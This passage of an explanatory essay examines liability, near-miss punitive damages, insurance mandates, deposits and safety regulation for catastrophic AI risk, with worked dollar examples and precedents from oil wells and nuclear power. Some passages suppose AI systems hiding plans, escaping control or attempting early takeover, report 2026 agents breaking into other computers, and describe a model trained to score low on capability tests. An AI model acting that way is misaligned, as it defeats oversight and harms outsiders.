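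But the damages depend heavily on each yes-or-no finding. Suppose the jury finds that the clinical trial system acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks and deceived people. If *M* is $10m, *F* has to be about 4.65 to produce Weil's total of $2.01bn for these three conditions. If the jury also finds that the owner was negligent in monitoring the system, the damages rise to $9.3bn. If it instead decides that the system couldn't do a wide range of tasks, leaving only two conditions, they fall to about $430m.

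On AXRP, Weil objects that the formula is fairly arbitrary, weights every condition equally, and treats matters of degree as yes-or-no questions, when a system might be "sorta kinda self-improving". He would accept a fixed formula in a statute if it tracked the risk well and had terms a jury could estimate, but he doesn't think anyone has found one yet. His own formula targets the risk more directly, but nobody can currently measure its most important terms.

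### Will the near miss come first?

Near-miss damages work only if the small accident happens before the catastrophe. Hanson thinks this is likely. The extreme scenario he has in mind requires many things to go wrong together, so he expects many more cases in which only some do. For example, an AI system might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owner's control without being capable enough to do terrible damage.

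Filan worries that very capable systems might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil answers that a capable system may still get caught, perhaps because its goals concern only a short task and not what happens afterwards. It might also attempt a takeover too early, to act before its developer can change its goals. These are reasonable guesses about systems that don't exist yet. Weil concedes that if some kinds of catastrophe have no smaller version, lawmakers will need other tools.

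Weil points out that liability can make a developer more careful even if nobody suffers a near miss, as long as the developer expects that one is likely to precede any catastrophe.

How likely? Go back to the $3bn developer and the $10bn disaster, of which victims could never collect $7bn. To keep the sums simple, suppose a near miss wouldn't change the chance of the disaster. After a near miss, the court would award punitive damages of 2% of $7bn, or $140m, if the developer had skipped the testing. If it had done the testing, the award would be 1% of $7bn, or $70m. If a near miss is certain, the testing therefore saves $70m in punitive damages as well as the original $30m. That comes to $100m, the same as for a developer that could pay in full. (The payment may also come years earlier, so the developer discounts it less.)

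If the chance of a near miss is only one in ten, testing saves the developer $30m plus $7m, which is too little to make it test. It tests only if the chance is more than one in seven.

A court could correct for the rarity of near misses by dividing the award by their probability, just as Shavell's multiplier corrects for injurers who escape liability. If the chance of a near miss were 10%, the court would award $1.4bn instead of $140m, and the developer could still pay. If the chance were 1%, the award would have to be $14bn, and the developer would be judgment-proof again.

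Weil's formula makes this correction if courts read it strictly. Suppose the clinical trial accident had only a 10% chance of happening. The expected harm *C*ₜ is then $1m instead of $10m, and each patient's punitive damages rise from $20m to $200m. But Weil also says that courts can estimate *C*ₜ by measuring how much compensable harm the system has done. That returns *C*ₜ to $10m and the total award to $2bn. Since the developer had only a 10% chance of paying that award, it would have expected to pay $200m for a $2bn risk.

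### Fixing the small failures only

A developer can also avoid the damages by preventing near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely. Suppose a near miss has a 50% chance, and a $20m patch would cut that to 5% by blocking the most visible kind of misbehaviour, but would leave the 2% chance of catastrophe unchanged. The table shows what the $3bn developer expects to pay if the court awards $140m after a near miss when the developer has not done testing, and $70m when it has. It leaves out compensation for the near miss itself.

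| What the developer buys | Cost | Expected payment for the disaster | Expected punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $60m | $70m | $130m |
| Testing | $40m | $30m | $35m | $105m |
| Patch | $20m | $60m | $7m | $87m |
| Testing and patch | $60m | $30m | $3.5m | $93.5m |

The developer buys only the patch. If no patch had been available, the punitive damages would have led it to do the testing. The patch leaves the $10bn disaster as likely as before and makes it less likely that people will get a warning first.

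Weil admits that this could happen. He replies that courts should weight the elasticity heavily, so that most of the punitive damages fall on accidents that a developer can't prevent without also reducing the larger risk. This helps if there are several kinds of near miss and some of them have no cheap patch. In the example there is only one kind, and the cheapest way to prevent it doesn't reduce the risk of the disaster. Weil says punitive damages should not be available in that case. Without them, the developer wouldn't waste $20m on the patch, but it wouldn't do the testing either.

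Dividing the award by the chance of a near miss works better here. After the patch, the award for an untested system would rise to $140m divided by 5%, or $2.8bn. The patch therefore wouldn't reduce the developer's expected punitive damages, and the developer would do the testing. But $2.8bn is nearly everything the developer has, and a slightly better patch would raise the award above what it could pay. The court would also have to estimate how likely the near miss had been, after seeing that it had happened.

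It is unclear whether developers could remove the small failures so cheaply. A patch that stops an AI system from lying to patients might also make it more honest in general, which would reduce the large risk too. Weil sees no strong reason to expect that such patches would leave the large risk in place, but there seems to be little evidence either way.

### What a court would have to do

American courts would have to change a lot of law before they could award punitive damages for harm that never happened. Weil knows of no precedent for such awards. Punitive damages also require malice or recklessness, which he describes as conduct that even a normal unreasonable person would avoid. He expects victims of AI to have trouble proving ordinary negligence, which is a lower standard. Courts couldn't easily make an exception for AI alone, so the reform would affect every kind of tort.

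Ramakrishnan is more optimistic about proving fault in some cases. He thinks a developer would invite punitive damages for knowingly taking a risk if it released a dangerous model and then argued in court that it had no way to reduce the danger. But a jury would still be punishing the developer's attitude, and might choose a sum that had little to do with the size of the risk.

The constitutional limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is a particular problem for this proposal. In the clinical trial, the ratio is 200 to 1. If the patients had suffered only $10,000 of harm in total, the same risk would call for a ratio of 200,000 to 1. The award therefore becomes harder to justify when a near miss causes less harm. Courts have been reluctant to approve high multiples, though Weil notes that some precedents support them.

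Weil doesn't expect judges to adopt his plan. Courts have mostly ignored the multiplier that Shavell and the economist Mitchell Polinsky proposed long ago. A state legislature could remove the malice requirement by statute. Weil thinks this might also ease the constitutional problem, because developers would have advance notice, but the Supreme Court would have the final say.

The jury would then need a numerical estimate of the risk, which Weil suggests building up from safety tests. For each route to a catastrophe, experts would estimate the probability that the system was capable of it and the probability that a capable system would do it. If these were 10% and 2%, and the harm would be $1tn, that route would add $2bn to *N*. The total would be a minimum, because experts would miss some routes.

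The jury would also have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at release. This is hard because the jury knows about the accident, which suggests that the system was more dangerous than people thought. The accident also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw it. The jury would have to ignore both effects, although it could use the accident to decide which dangers to examine.

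Experts would disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe. Gil Friedman cites a 2023 survey of AI experts in which the median estimate for an extinction-level event was 5%, and a tenth of respondents said 25% or more. Those estimates are for AI in general, and a court would need an estimate for a single system. If one expert put the chance of a $1tn catastrophe at 0.01% and another put it at 1%, the jury would have to choose an amount between $100m and $10bn.

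Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts' risk estimates to be ad hoc and to vary a lot. He also doubts that juries could identify small harms that reliably correlate with the catastrophic risk. With such an unclear signal, a developer might benefit more from spending on good lawyers than on safety. Trout would prefer that developers pay a fee, based on experts' risk estimates, before they train a model.

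Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, even if nobody states it. A regulator has to guess before anything has gone wrong, while a jury knows how one system failed. This is a good answer to people who prefer regulation because the risk is hard to measure, but jury awards would still vary, and that matters more when a developer has limited assets. Suppose half of juries estimate a 0.2% risk at 0.02% and half at 0.38%. They award $200m or $3.8bn, which still averages $2bn. But a developer with $3bn can't pay the higher award in full, so it expects to pay only $1.6bn on average.

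Like DuPont, an AI developer may also avoid studies that could help a claimant, as Ramakrishnan warns, and Weil's plan needs tests that show what a system could do at its worst. He tries to address this by counting what the developer should have known as well as what it did know. A court could then hold a failure to test against the developer, but it would have even less evidence for estimating the risk.

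### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, including in the July attack on Hugging Face. Would these incidents count as near misses?

These incidents have a lot in common with the accidents Weil and Hanson describe. An AI system did something its developer hadn't intended and harmed outsiders, but the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. The systems clearly met Hanson's conditions of acting as agents and being able to do a wide range of tasks. Whether they met others, such as deception, theft and negligent monitoring, would depend on the details of each incident.

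It's less clear that any of these incidents could have become a catastrophe. A court would need to know what else the agents could have attacked, how much damage they could have done, and how likely that damage looked when the developer set them to work. An agent that can break into one company might also do great harm to a hospital or a power grid, or it might fail against better defences. The incidents are good evidence that agents can act outside their instructions, but they don't by themselves justify a figure like 0.2%.

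It is also unclear whether any of the victims has claimed damages. The state attorneys general who asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack were not suing for compensation. A company that suffered a brief intrusion may have lost little money and may prefer a private settlement or an apology to years in court, especially if it does business with the developer.

People have sued over other AI harms, including deaths linked to ChatGPT. Ramakrishnan reports that some of these lawsuits accuse OpenAI of squeezing months of planned safety testing into a week to release a model before a rival. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. These harms are terrible, and the families have every reason to sue, but it's hard to say whether a chatbot that encourages a vulnerable person to die has much to do with the risk of a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

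This is a problem for near-miss damages, because the incidents that most resemble a catastrophe may give nobody a strong reason to sue, while the lawsuits that reach court may concern a different kind of danger. Under Hanson's formula, *M* would at least make the award large enough for a lawsuit to be worth the trouble when the victims had lost very little. Under Weil's, even one claimant with a small loss could in theory collect the whole $2bn, if the courts approved a ratio in the hundreds of thousands.

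## Can insurance make developers pay before harm occurs?

A developer that has to insure a release pays the premium up front, whether or not anything goes wrong. Suppose the law requires the developer in the running example to buy cover for the whole $10bn disaster. An insurer that knows the risk and adds nothing for its own costs would charge $200m (2% of $10bn) for an untested system and $100m (1%) for a tested one. Testing costs $40m and lowers the premium by $100m, so the developer does it.

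Even a developer that thinks a disaster is impossible would do the testing, because it would cut the premium from $200m to $100m. A developer worth only $3bn would test too, because the insurer would have to pay the full $10bn after a disaster and would base the premium on that amount. Insurance also helps when the harm would come years later. If the insurer expected to pay in eight years, it could invest the premium until then and charge less. At a return of 4% a year, testing would lower the premium by $73m, which is still more than the testing costs.

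All of this assumes the insurer charges less for a tested system. The table shows how much testing is worth to three developers if payment is immediate. The first two could pay $10bn themselves.

| Arrangement | Knows the risk | Believes in a quarter of the risk | Knows the risk but has only $3bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $100m | $25m | $30m |
| Full insurance, lower premium for testing | $100m | $100m | $100m |
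| Full insurance, same premium either way | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the premium is the same whether or not a developer tests, insurance makes the first developer less careful, because it would have tested without insurance and now has no reason to. Economists call this *moral hazard*. The other two would have skipped the testing anyway. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes the more general point that insurance can reduce harm where something such as optimism or a lack of money was already weakening liability, but only if the insurer also does enough to outweigh the moral hazard.

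Insurers can encourage a developer to be careful by inspecting it, refusing to cover it, or leaving it to pay part of any loss. Suppose testing costs $40m and the policy covers only losses above the first $3bn. A developer that knows the risk expects testing to save it $30m in payments for losses, so a $10m discount on the premium is enough to persuade it to test. A developer that denies there is any risk expects no saving, so it needs a discount of $40m.

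Insurance can't replace liability, though. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that premiums stop tracking the risk if developers don't have to pay for the harm they cause. An insurer charges for the claims it expects to pay, not for the harm it expects to happen. If victims had only a one-in-four chance of winning, the premium would be $50m without the testing and $25m with it, and the developer would skip the testing to save $15m. If Congress shielded developers from all lawsuits, they could buy the required insurance for almost nothing.

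### The cost when nothing goes wrong

People who doubt that AI is dangerous can accept ordinary liability because they expect nobody to have to pay. That reason doesn't apply to compulsory insurance, because developers pay premiums before anyone knows whether the doubters are right, and the amount depends on how large the insurer believes the risk is.

An insurer that knows harm is unlikely would still charge little, about $2m to cover a 0.02% chance of the disaster. But if the insurer can't tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, and thinks there is a 75% chance that the risk is 2% and a 25% chance that it is 0.02%, it would charge about $150m, or $75m after testing. A developer that knows it is safe would then spend $40m on testing to save $75m, although the testing prevents only $1m of expected harm. The net loss to the world is $39m, the same as if the legislature had made the testing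 compulsory.

This developer would gain about $113m if it could prove to the insurer that its risk was only 0.02%. Ordinary liability gives it no such reason to produce evidence of safety, because that rule already costs it almost nothing. The insurance requirement might produce useful evidence or just expensive paperwork, depending on how well the insurer can tell them apart.

Someone also has to keep money available to pay the claim. Suppose investors set aside the full $10bn and want an extra 5% for putting it at risk. That adds $500m to the premium, whether or not the developer tests. Suppose also that a release would earn the developer $300m and benefit nobody else. After $40m for testing and $100m of remaining expected harm, the release is worth $160m to the world. But the $600m premium is more than the release would earn, so the developer cancels it. An insurer that also covers hurricanes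 and earthquakes needs less capital for each risk, because the disasters it covers rarely all happen at once. The 5% is invented, but with rare disasters, the cost of holding capital could easily exceed the expected claims.

### A deposit before deployment

The law could instead require the developer to deposit its own money and get it back if nothing goes wrong. This ensures that victims can collect, but it does little to correct the developer's optimism. A developer that thinks the risk is a quarter of its actual size expects to get its $10bn back, so it still values the testing at $25m. The deposit also costs the developer $1.1bn a year if it could earn 15% on the money elsewhere and the account pays 4%.

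A developer's optimism matters less under Tan's scheme, in which the developer loses its deposit if it deploys without a safety certificate, even if no harm follows. In the running example, a $50m deposit would be enough, because the developer would have to choose between spending $40m on the testing and losing $50m, however small it thought the danger was. Because the loss comes at deployment, it could also deter a developer from risking a disaster that would leave nobody to sue. But someone has to decide in advance what a certificate requires, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

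Tan calls the deposit needed for full deterrence, twice each player's loss from a catastrophe, impossible in practice. His own description of the scheme suggests a smaller sum. In his equation, the developer loses the deposit only if the system is unsafe, so going first is worth

*πV* − (1 − *π*)(*D* + *B*) − *I*

where *B* is the deposit, *V* the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, *π* the probability that the system is safe and *D* each player's loss if it isn't. If a developer without a certificate always loses the deposit, going first is worth

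*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *B* − *I*

If, as before, the chance of catastrophe is 10% and each player would lose $200bn, the first version needs a deposit of $400bn to stop the players racing too soon. The second needs only $40bn, because the developer is certain to lose it. Even $40bn is an enormous deposit, though the richest technology companies could conceivably raise it. Tan adds that a smaller deposit would also help, because developers would need a larger prize to risk unsafe deployment if it were more expensive.

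However, the certificate has to be good evidence that a system is safe. If a certified system still had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, developers would get their deposits back and the world would be no safer.

### Texas oil wells

The best evidence that paying in advance makes companies safer comes from oil and gas. When a well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it with cement to keep it from polluting groundwater. A small firm could avoid the expense by going bankrupt. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every producer to have a bond. Almost all of them bought a *surety bond*, in which an insurer promises to pay the state, up to a fixed amount, for damage that a bankrupt producer leaves behind.

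*Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) studied a bond requirement for producers that operate wells. A producer with up to ten wells could comply with a single $25,000 bond, while one with more than a hundred needed $250,000. Insurers normally charged between 1% and 2.5% of the bond each year, but a firm with weak finances or a bad safety record might pay more than 10% or 15%. A $25,000 bond could therefore cost a safe firm a few hundred dollars a year and a risky one a few thousand. Insurers could also demand collateral from risky firms.

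Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. Renewal dates depended on when the firm had first applied, which was unrelated to its safety. Some firms therefore needed a bond as soon as the rule took effect in early 2002, while others had most of a year longer. This let Boomhower separate the rule's effect from other changes in the industry, such as a fall in the oil price.

The number of firms leaving the industry each month jumped from about 60 to about 120, stayed high for the 12 months of the rollout, and then fell back. Boomhower estimates that the rule drove out about 6% of producers overall and about 12% of the smallest two-fifths, but had no effect on exits among the largest fifth. The firms that left tended to have worse environmental records. Among the smallest 80% of firms, those that stayed cut their oil production by about 4% on average.

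After the change, fewer firms abandoned unplugged wells, and there were fewer blowouts and violations of water protection rules. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), violations fell noticeably among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones, as we'd expect if small firms had been relying on bankruptcy. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), the published version of the study, finds that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

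Some of the improvement came from dangerous firms closing, which could happen even if insurers didn't know how carefully each firm worked. Suppose an AI insurer can't see whether a developer has done the testing, assumes that it hasn't, and charges $200m. A developer whose release would earn only $100m then cancels it. The premium stops a release that would have left the world $100m worse off, although it doesn't make anyone test.

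The Texas bonds were small compared with the cost of cleaning up. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the typical cost of plugging an American well at $20,000 to $180,000, so plugging ten wells might cost $200,000 to $1.8m, against a bond of $25,000. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reported that bonds covered only a sixth of the state's clean-up costs in 2015. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that required bonds were too low to cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well in 11 of the 13 states examined. It's encouraging that even small bonds had a large effect, but taxpayers still pay for most of the clean-up.

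Producers can also avoid cleanup costs by selling their wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that wells earning little money are often sold, and are especially likely to go to firms with low revenue. The new owners are less likely to plug them. An AI developer might similarly license its riskiest model to a small company with few assets, unless the law required that company to carry as much insurance as the developer.

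AI development is harder to insure than oil production. Texas had more than 5,000 oil producers and a long record of violations, and the type of damage was well understood. Insurers could learn a lot from a firm's accounts and history. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and none has caused the kind of disaster that a catastrophe policy would cover.

### Cyber insurance and AI

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect insurers to fail at making AI developers more careful. They think insurers could handle self-driving car accidents, which are visible and frequent, but not the most serious AI risks. Their evidence is cyber insurance, where insurers have tried for more than two decades to make their customers safer, without much success.

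Cyber insurers had little data because the law didn't require companies to report most attacks. The data they did collect went out of date as attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, insurers faced so many unexpected ransomware claims that they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. They also struggled to tell which customers were careful. Most relied on long questionnaires, which often missed whether a company had set up its defences properly. They then based the premium mainly on the company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security saved little or nothing, like the developers in the last row of the first table.

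Insurers didn't know which precautions to demand, either. Their claims records often lacked details of the victim's defences, because the lawyers they sent to manage an incident didn't want to create evidence for a lawsuit. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers would also help customers limit their liability without reducing the risk.

A lack of past claims would be a bigger problem for insuring AI catastrophes than it was for insuring cyberattacks. Suppose five developers each make one release a year, and each release has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. An insurer would wait ten years on average for the first disaster, and the chance of seeing none in ten years is more than one in three. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the risk per release was 0.02% rather than 2%.

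Insurers can refuse to cover a risk they can't price. Since January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered wording that excludes generative AI harms from general liability cover. Some specialist firms do want to insure AI risks, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Cristian Trout, who works there, wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and says the company didn't fund it. He accepts that ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, and doesn't expect the right kind of insurance to appear unless governments intervene.

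### One insurer for a few developers

Trout proposes a narrow mandate that would require a few major developers to carry insurance with high limits, covering only catastrophes that hurt strangers. He thinks this would do more good than a broad mandate, which would require cover for all sorts of AI harm, with low limits and few restrictions on who could provide it. Customers and competitors already put some pressure on companies to avoid ordinary product accidents, he argues, and developers are most likely to misjudge catastrophes that hurt strangers.

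He would like them all to use one specialised insurer, ideally a *mutual*, which its customers own together. He would ban pure *captives*, insurers that a single company sets up to insure itself. If a developer alone owned its insurer, the premium would just move from one of its accounts to another.

A single insurer would deal well with part of the problem seen in cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff report that cyber insurers avoided thorough inspections because customers and brokers might have gone to a less demanding rival. If the law required AI developers to buy from one insurer, they couldn't switch. A single insurer would also have more reason to pay for safety research, because no rival could use the results to win its customers.

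A mutual doesn't solve the lack of data. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects insurers to work out how a disaster could happen and estimate the probability of each step, as nuclear insurers do, instead of relying on past claims. That seems more promising than waiting for disasters. But an insurer would need a good understanding of how AI systems fail, and there is little agreement about that even among the people who build them. A mutual might also share its owners' optimism. If all five developers thought the risk was a quarter of its true size, their insurer might charge $50m for an untested system and $25m for a tested one, and the $25m saving would be too small to persuade any of them to test.

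A single outside insurer could make the opposite mistake and charge far too much, which is why Trout suggests regulating premiums. With several insurers, a developer would tend to buy from the one with the lowest estimate of the risk, which may be too low. Trout notes that insurers often add a charge for uncertainty, probably to protect themselves from this.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is Trout's main model. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear liability has two layers. Since 2024, each large plant has needed $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owner of every reactor in the country has to contribute afterwards, up to about $158m per reactor. The two layers total roughly $16bn, which is also the limit on the industry's liability.

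So owners pay in advance for only a small part of the cover. The second layer costs them nothing unless there is a serious accident, but it makes them liable for each other's mistakes, much as Gil Friedman's proposal would do for AI developers.

One company, American Nuclear Insurers, provides the private liability cover. Its specialised engineers inspect plants and share their recommendations with the owners. A separate mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up to supervise itself. Trout reports that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

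Insurance was not the only thing keeping nuclear plants safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every reactor and can shut one down. Trout himself lists the constant threat of government action among the reasons self-regulation worked. Reactors also change slowly, so what an engineer learns from inspecting one this year will probably still apply next year.

Trout proposes strict liability for what he calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. Only the developer would be liable, which would keep down legal costs and the total amount insurers have at stake. The liability would have a limit, perhaps around $200bn, and developers would have to insure it.

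Trout points out that even with a limit on its liability, a company that has to insure an amount well above its assets faces more liability than it would with no limit and no insurance. For example, a developer worth $3bn has a stronger reason to be careful if it has to insure $200bn of harm.

The harm above the insurance limit can still be very large. Suppose a precaution reduces the chance of a $1tn disaster by one percentage point. It prevents $10bn of expected harm but lowers the premium by only $2bn under a $200bn limit, or $160m under a $16bn limit. If the precaution costs $3bn, it is well worth taking, but neither saving would be enough to make the developer take it.

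Trout doubts that a limit much above $200bn would make developers more careful. He thinks they would just do less. But everyone else should want them to do less if a system's expected harm is greater than its value.

### Cover that rises with the danger

Weil wants legislatures to require insurance for both training and deploying advanced AI. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, a Berkman Klein Center talk at Harvard, he proposes that the required cover rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A company whose model can only summarise emails might need very little cover, while one whose model could help someone make a biological weapon might need billions. This should be easier on small developers than a fixed requirement, and it puts most of the cost on developers whose models are most likely to cause more harm than they could pay for.

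He doesn't expect insurance to cover everything. His near-miss damages would extend liability above the insured amount, whereas liability under Price-Anderson stops at the Act's limit.

If the required cover depended on a model's dangerous capabilities, someone would have to measure them, and developers would have a reason to make them look small. Suppose the required cover is $1bn below some threshold and $10bn above it. For an untested system with a 2% chance of causing harm that exceeds either amount, crossing the threshold raises the premium from $20m to $200m. A developer could save $180m by choosing a test on which its model scores just below the threshold, or by training the model to do badly on the test. Raising the required cover gradually would remove the jump, but each point off the score would then lower the premium.

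Training is harder to insure than deployment, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. A developer could buy cover based on its plans and increase it as the model improves. But if the insurer refused to increase the cover during training, the developer would have to stop a project it might already have spent billions on.

An insurance requirement can also turn into a ban. If no company will sell $10bn of cover, a developer can't legally release the model, however safe it is. That might be reasonable if insurers have found a danger, but they may refuse only because they know too little. Trout suggests that the government could step in for strictly uninsurable risks, as it does for some terrorism losses. Officials would then have to decide how much to charge, and if they charged every developer the same, developers would again have no reason to pay for the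 testing.

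## When are rules that apply before harm worth their cost?

A legislature that wants developers to do the extra testing could also require it directly. The developer in the running example would then have to spend $40m on testing before release, whatever it thought of the danger.

On the low-cost argument, this rule seems to cost more than it is worth. The developer pays the $40m however unlikely the harm is, and if harm was always very unlikely, liability would have cost it almost nothing. On the expectations view, a rule that applies before harm may be the only thing that affects a developer that doesn't expect to pay later. Such a developer can ignore a lawsuit it thinks will never come, but it still has to do the testing to release its system legally.

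### The requirement against liability

Suppose the legislature thinks the testing is equally likely to prevent $100m of expected harm (if the risk is 2%) or $1m (if it is 0.02%). The table compares the results of each policy with the results if the developer never tests.

| Policy | Testing prevents $100m | Testing prevents $1m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require the testing | gains $60m | loses $39m | gains $10.5m |
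| Liability, if the developer knows the risk and expects to pay in full | gains $60m | no change | gains $30m |
| Liability, if it fails to make the developer test | no change | no change | no change |

Liability that works perfectly is worth nearly three times as much as the testing requirement, because a developer that knows it is safe skips the testing. If liability fails, the requirement is worth $10.5m more.

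The legislature won't know in advance whether liability will work. Let *q* be the chance that the risk is high, and *w* the chance that liability would then persuade the developer to test. The average gains, in millions of dollars, are:

- Requirement: *60q* − *39(1* − *q)*
- Liability: *60qw*

With even odds, the two are equal when *w* is 35%. Only the dangerous developer's response matters here, because a safe developer should skip the testing anyway.

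| Chance that the risk is high | Average gain from the requirement | Liability is better if its chance of working is above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | loses $14m | 0% |
| 50% | $10.5m | 35% |
| 75% | $35m | 78% |
| 90% | $50m | 93% |

Compulsory testing is worse than doing nothing if the chance of high risk is below about 39%. So a legislature that is fairly sure AI is safe has good reason to reject it, even if it thinks liability hardly works. A legislature that is fairly sure AI is dangerous should require testing unless it is very confident that liability works.

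The result also depends on the legislature choosing the right test. If the required test is only half as effective as the legislature believes, the requirement loses about $15m on average. The figures leave out the regulator's own costs and any loss to users from a later release. If these exceed $10.5m per release, they outweigh the gain.

A testing requirement also works only if developers obey it. If inspectors would catch only half of the developers that skip a $40m test, the fine has to be more than $80m to make the test worthwhile. So a requirement, like liability, depends on what developers expect, but they can more easily believe in an inspection and a fine than in a disaster, a lawsuit and a judgment.

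### Shavell's four tests

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that determine whether liability or regulation is the better way to control a risk:

1. Whether the regulator or the company knows more about the risk.
2. Whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do.
3. Whether it might escape being sued.
4. How much each system costs to run.

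Liability has an advantage over rules when companies know more than regulators, because the companies can then choose better precautions for themselves. This seems clearly true of frontier AI, where most of the technical expertise is inside a few companies and a regulator would struggle to hire experts independent of them. Ramakrishnan points out that former lab employees founded many of the leading outside testing groups and make up much of their staff. Some of these employees may still own shares in the labs, and the groups need the labs' permission to test their models.

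A developer can know more than a regulator about how its model was trained and what the model did in tests, but it may still have little idea whether the chance of a catastrophe is 2% or 0.02%. It also has commercial reasons to prefer the lower figure. A regulator that collected incident reports from every developer might notice a pattern that no single company could see.

When the possible harm is catastrophic, a developer may be unable to pay for it, as with the $3bn developer that refused the testing. This is a reason for rules that apply before harm. The reason is weaker for smaller harms, such as an AI sales agent defrauding some customers, because a large developer can easily pay for them.

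The chance that a developer escapes a lawsuit varies just as much. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which company's. Even when the cause is clear, judges sometimes limit a company's liability because they think an "enormous" or "indeterminate" bill would be unfair. So a developer might not have to pay for a very large disaster even if it could afford to.

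Liability has a built-in advantage in running costs over rules that apply before harm. Shavell explains in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that regulators normally check compliance whether or not anyone has been hurt, while courts examine a company's care only after harm. Suppose there are 100 releases, each with a 2% chance of disaster, and a proper inspection costs $2m. Inspecting them all would cost $200m. On average, courts would examine only two, so even at $20m a trial the total would be $40m. Courts can therefore afford to examine each case in more detail.

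This is the low-cost argument applied to public money, and it seems right. But it matters less for frontier AI than for most industries, because there are few developers to inspect. In the even-odds example, the requirement would still produce a gain of $8.5m after subtracting $2m for an inspection.

In the working-paper version of the four tests, Shavell (1983) concluded that liability should mainly control the typical accidents that tort law already deals with, while the law should directly constrain activities that seriously threaten health or the environment. AI can cause both kinds of harm, so the tests don't give one answer for the whole technology. For a chatbot that gives a customer bad advice about a refund, liability is probably enough. For a possible catastrophe, the developer's inability to pay and its chance of escaping suit both favour a rule that applies before harm. The main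 argument against such a rule is that the regulator may not know what to require.

### Using both together

A legislature can combine safety rules with liability. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that neither is necessarily better and that using both is generally better than using either alone. A regulator without perfect information can't set the right level of care for every company. Liability lets each company use its own information, but it deters too little if the company might escape suit or be unable to pay. When both are used, a modest minimum standard prevents the worst neglect, and the threat of liability pushes the more dangerous companies to do more than the minimum.

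Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. In their model, companies can pay in full and victims always sue, but nobody knows in advance how much care a court will demand under a negligence rule. Let *R(x)* be the chance that a court finds a developer negligent after it has spent *x* on precaution. In the notation of the precaution model, the developer minimises

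*x + R(x)p(x)H*

Another dollar of precaution now helps the developer in two ways. It makes harm less likely, and it makes a finding of negligence less likely if harm occurs. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in an earlier working paper with the same title, worked out when the developer spends too little:

- It is very unsure what the court will demand, so a bit more care hardly changes its chance of losing.
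- It expects the court to be too lenient.
- Extra precaution is expensive at the level that would be best for society.

If the developer has a fairly good idea of how much care a court will require, it may instead spend too much on care, because a little extra makes it almost certain to win. The working paper's example of great uncertainty is genetic engineering, a new technology. Frontier AI is probably in the same position, since courts have hardly ever decided what care the developer of a general-purpose model owes.

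A safety rule can help here even if it requires less than the ideal amount of care. Suppose a developer can do no testing, basic testing for $10m, or thorough testing for $40m, and thorough testing is best for the world. The developer thinks there is a 70% chance that a court would demand no testing, a 15% chance that it would demand basic testing, and a 15% chance that it would demand thorough testing. If the law then requires basic testing, the developer rules out the possibility that a court would demand none, and gives each of the other two a 50% chance.

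| Testing | Cost | Expected harm | Developer's expected cost without the rule | Developer's expected cost with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200m | $60m | not allowed |
| Basic | $10m | $150m | $32.5m | $85m |
| Thorough | $40m | $100m | $40m | $40m |

The rule requires only the basic testing that the developer would do anyway, yet it leads the developer to test thoroughly. This is because the rule raises the developer's chance of losing in court after basic testing from 15% to 50%, so basic testing is no longer cheaper once expected damages are included. For this reason, Kolstad and colleagues say that a legislature using both safety rules and liability should set the safety standard lower than it would if there were no liability.

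The result depends on how developers react to the rule. A developer might take it as a sign that courts will accept basic testing. It would then shift the 70% to that possibility, still see only a 15% chance of losing, and continue with basic testing. Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions about combining the tools depend on how a company revises its beliefs. Those conclusions also needed one more mild premise, which Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) supplied in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*. If companies were already taking too much care, adding a rule would make things worse.

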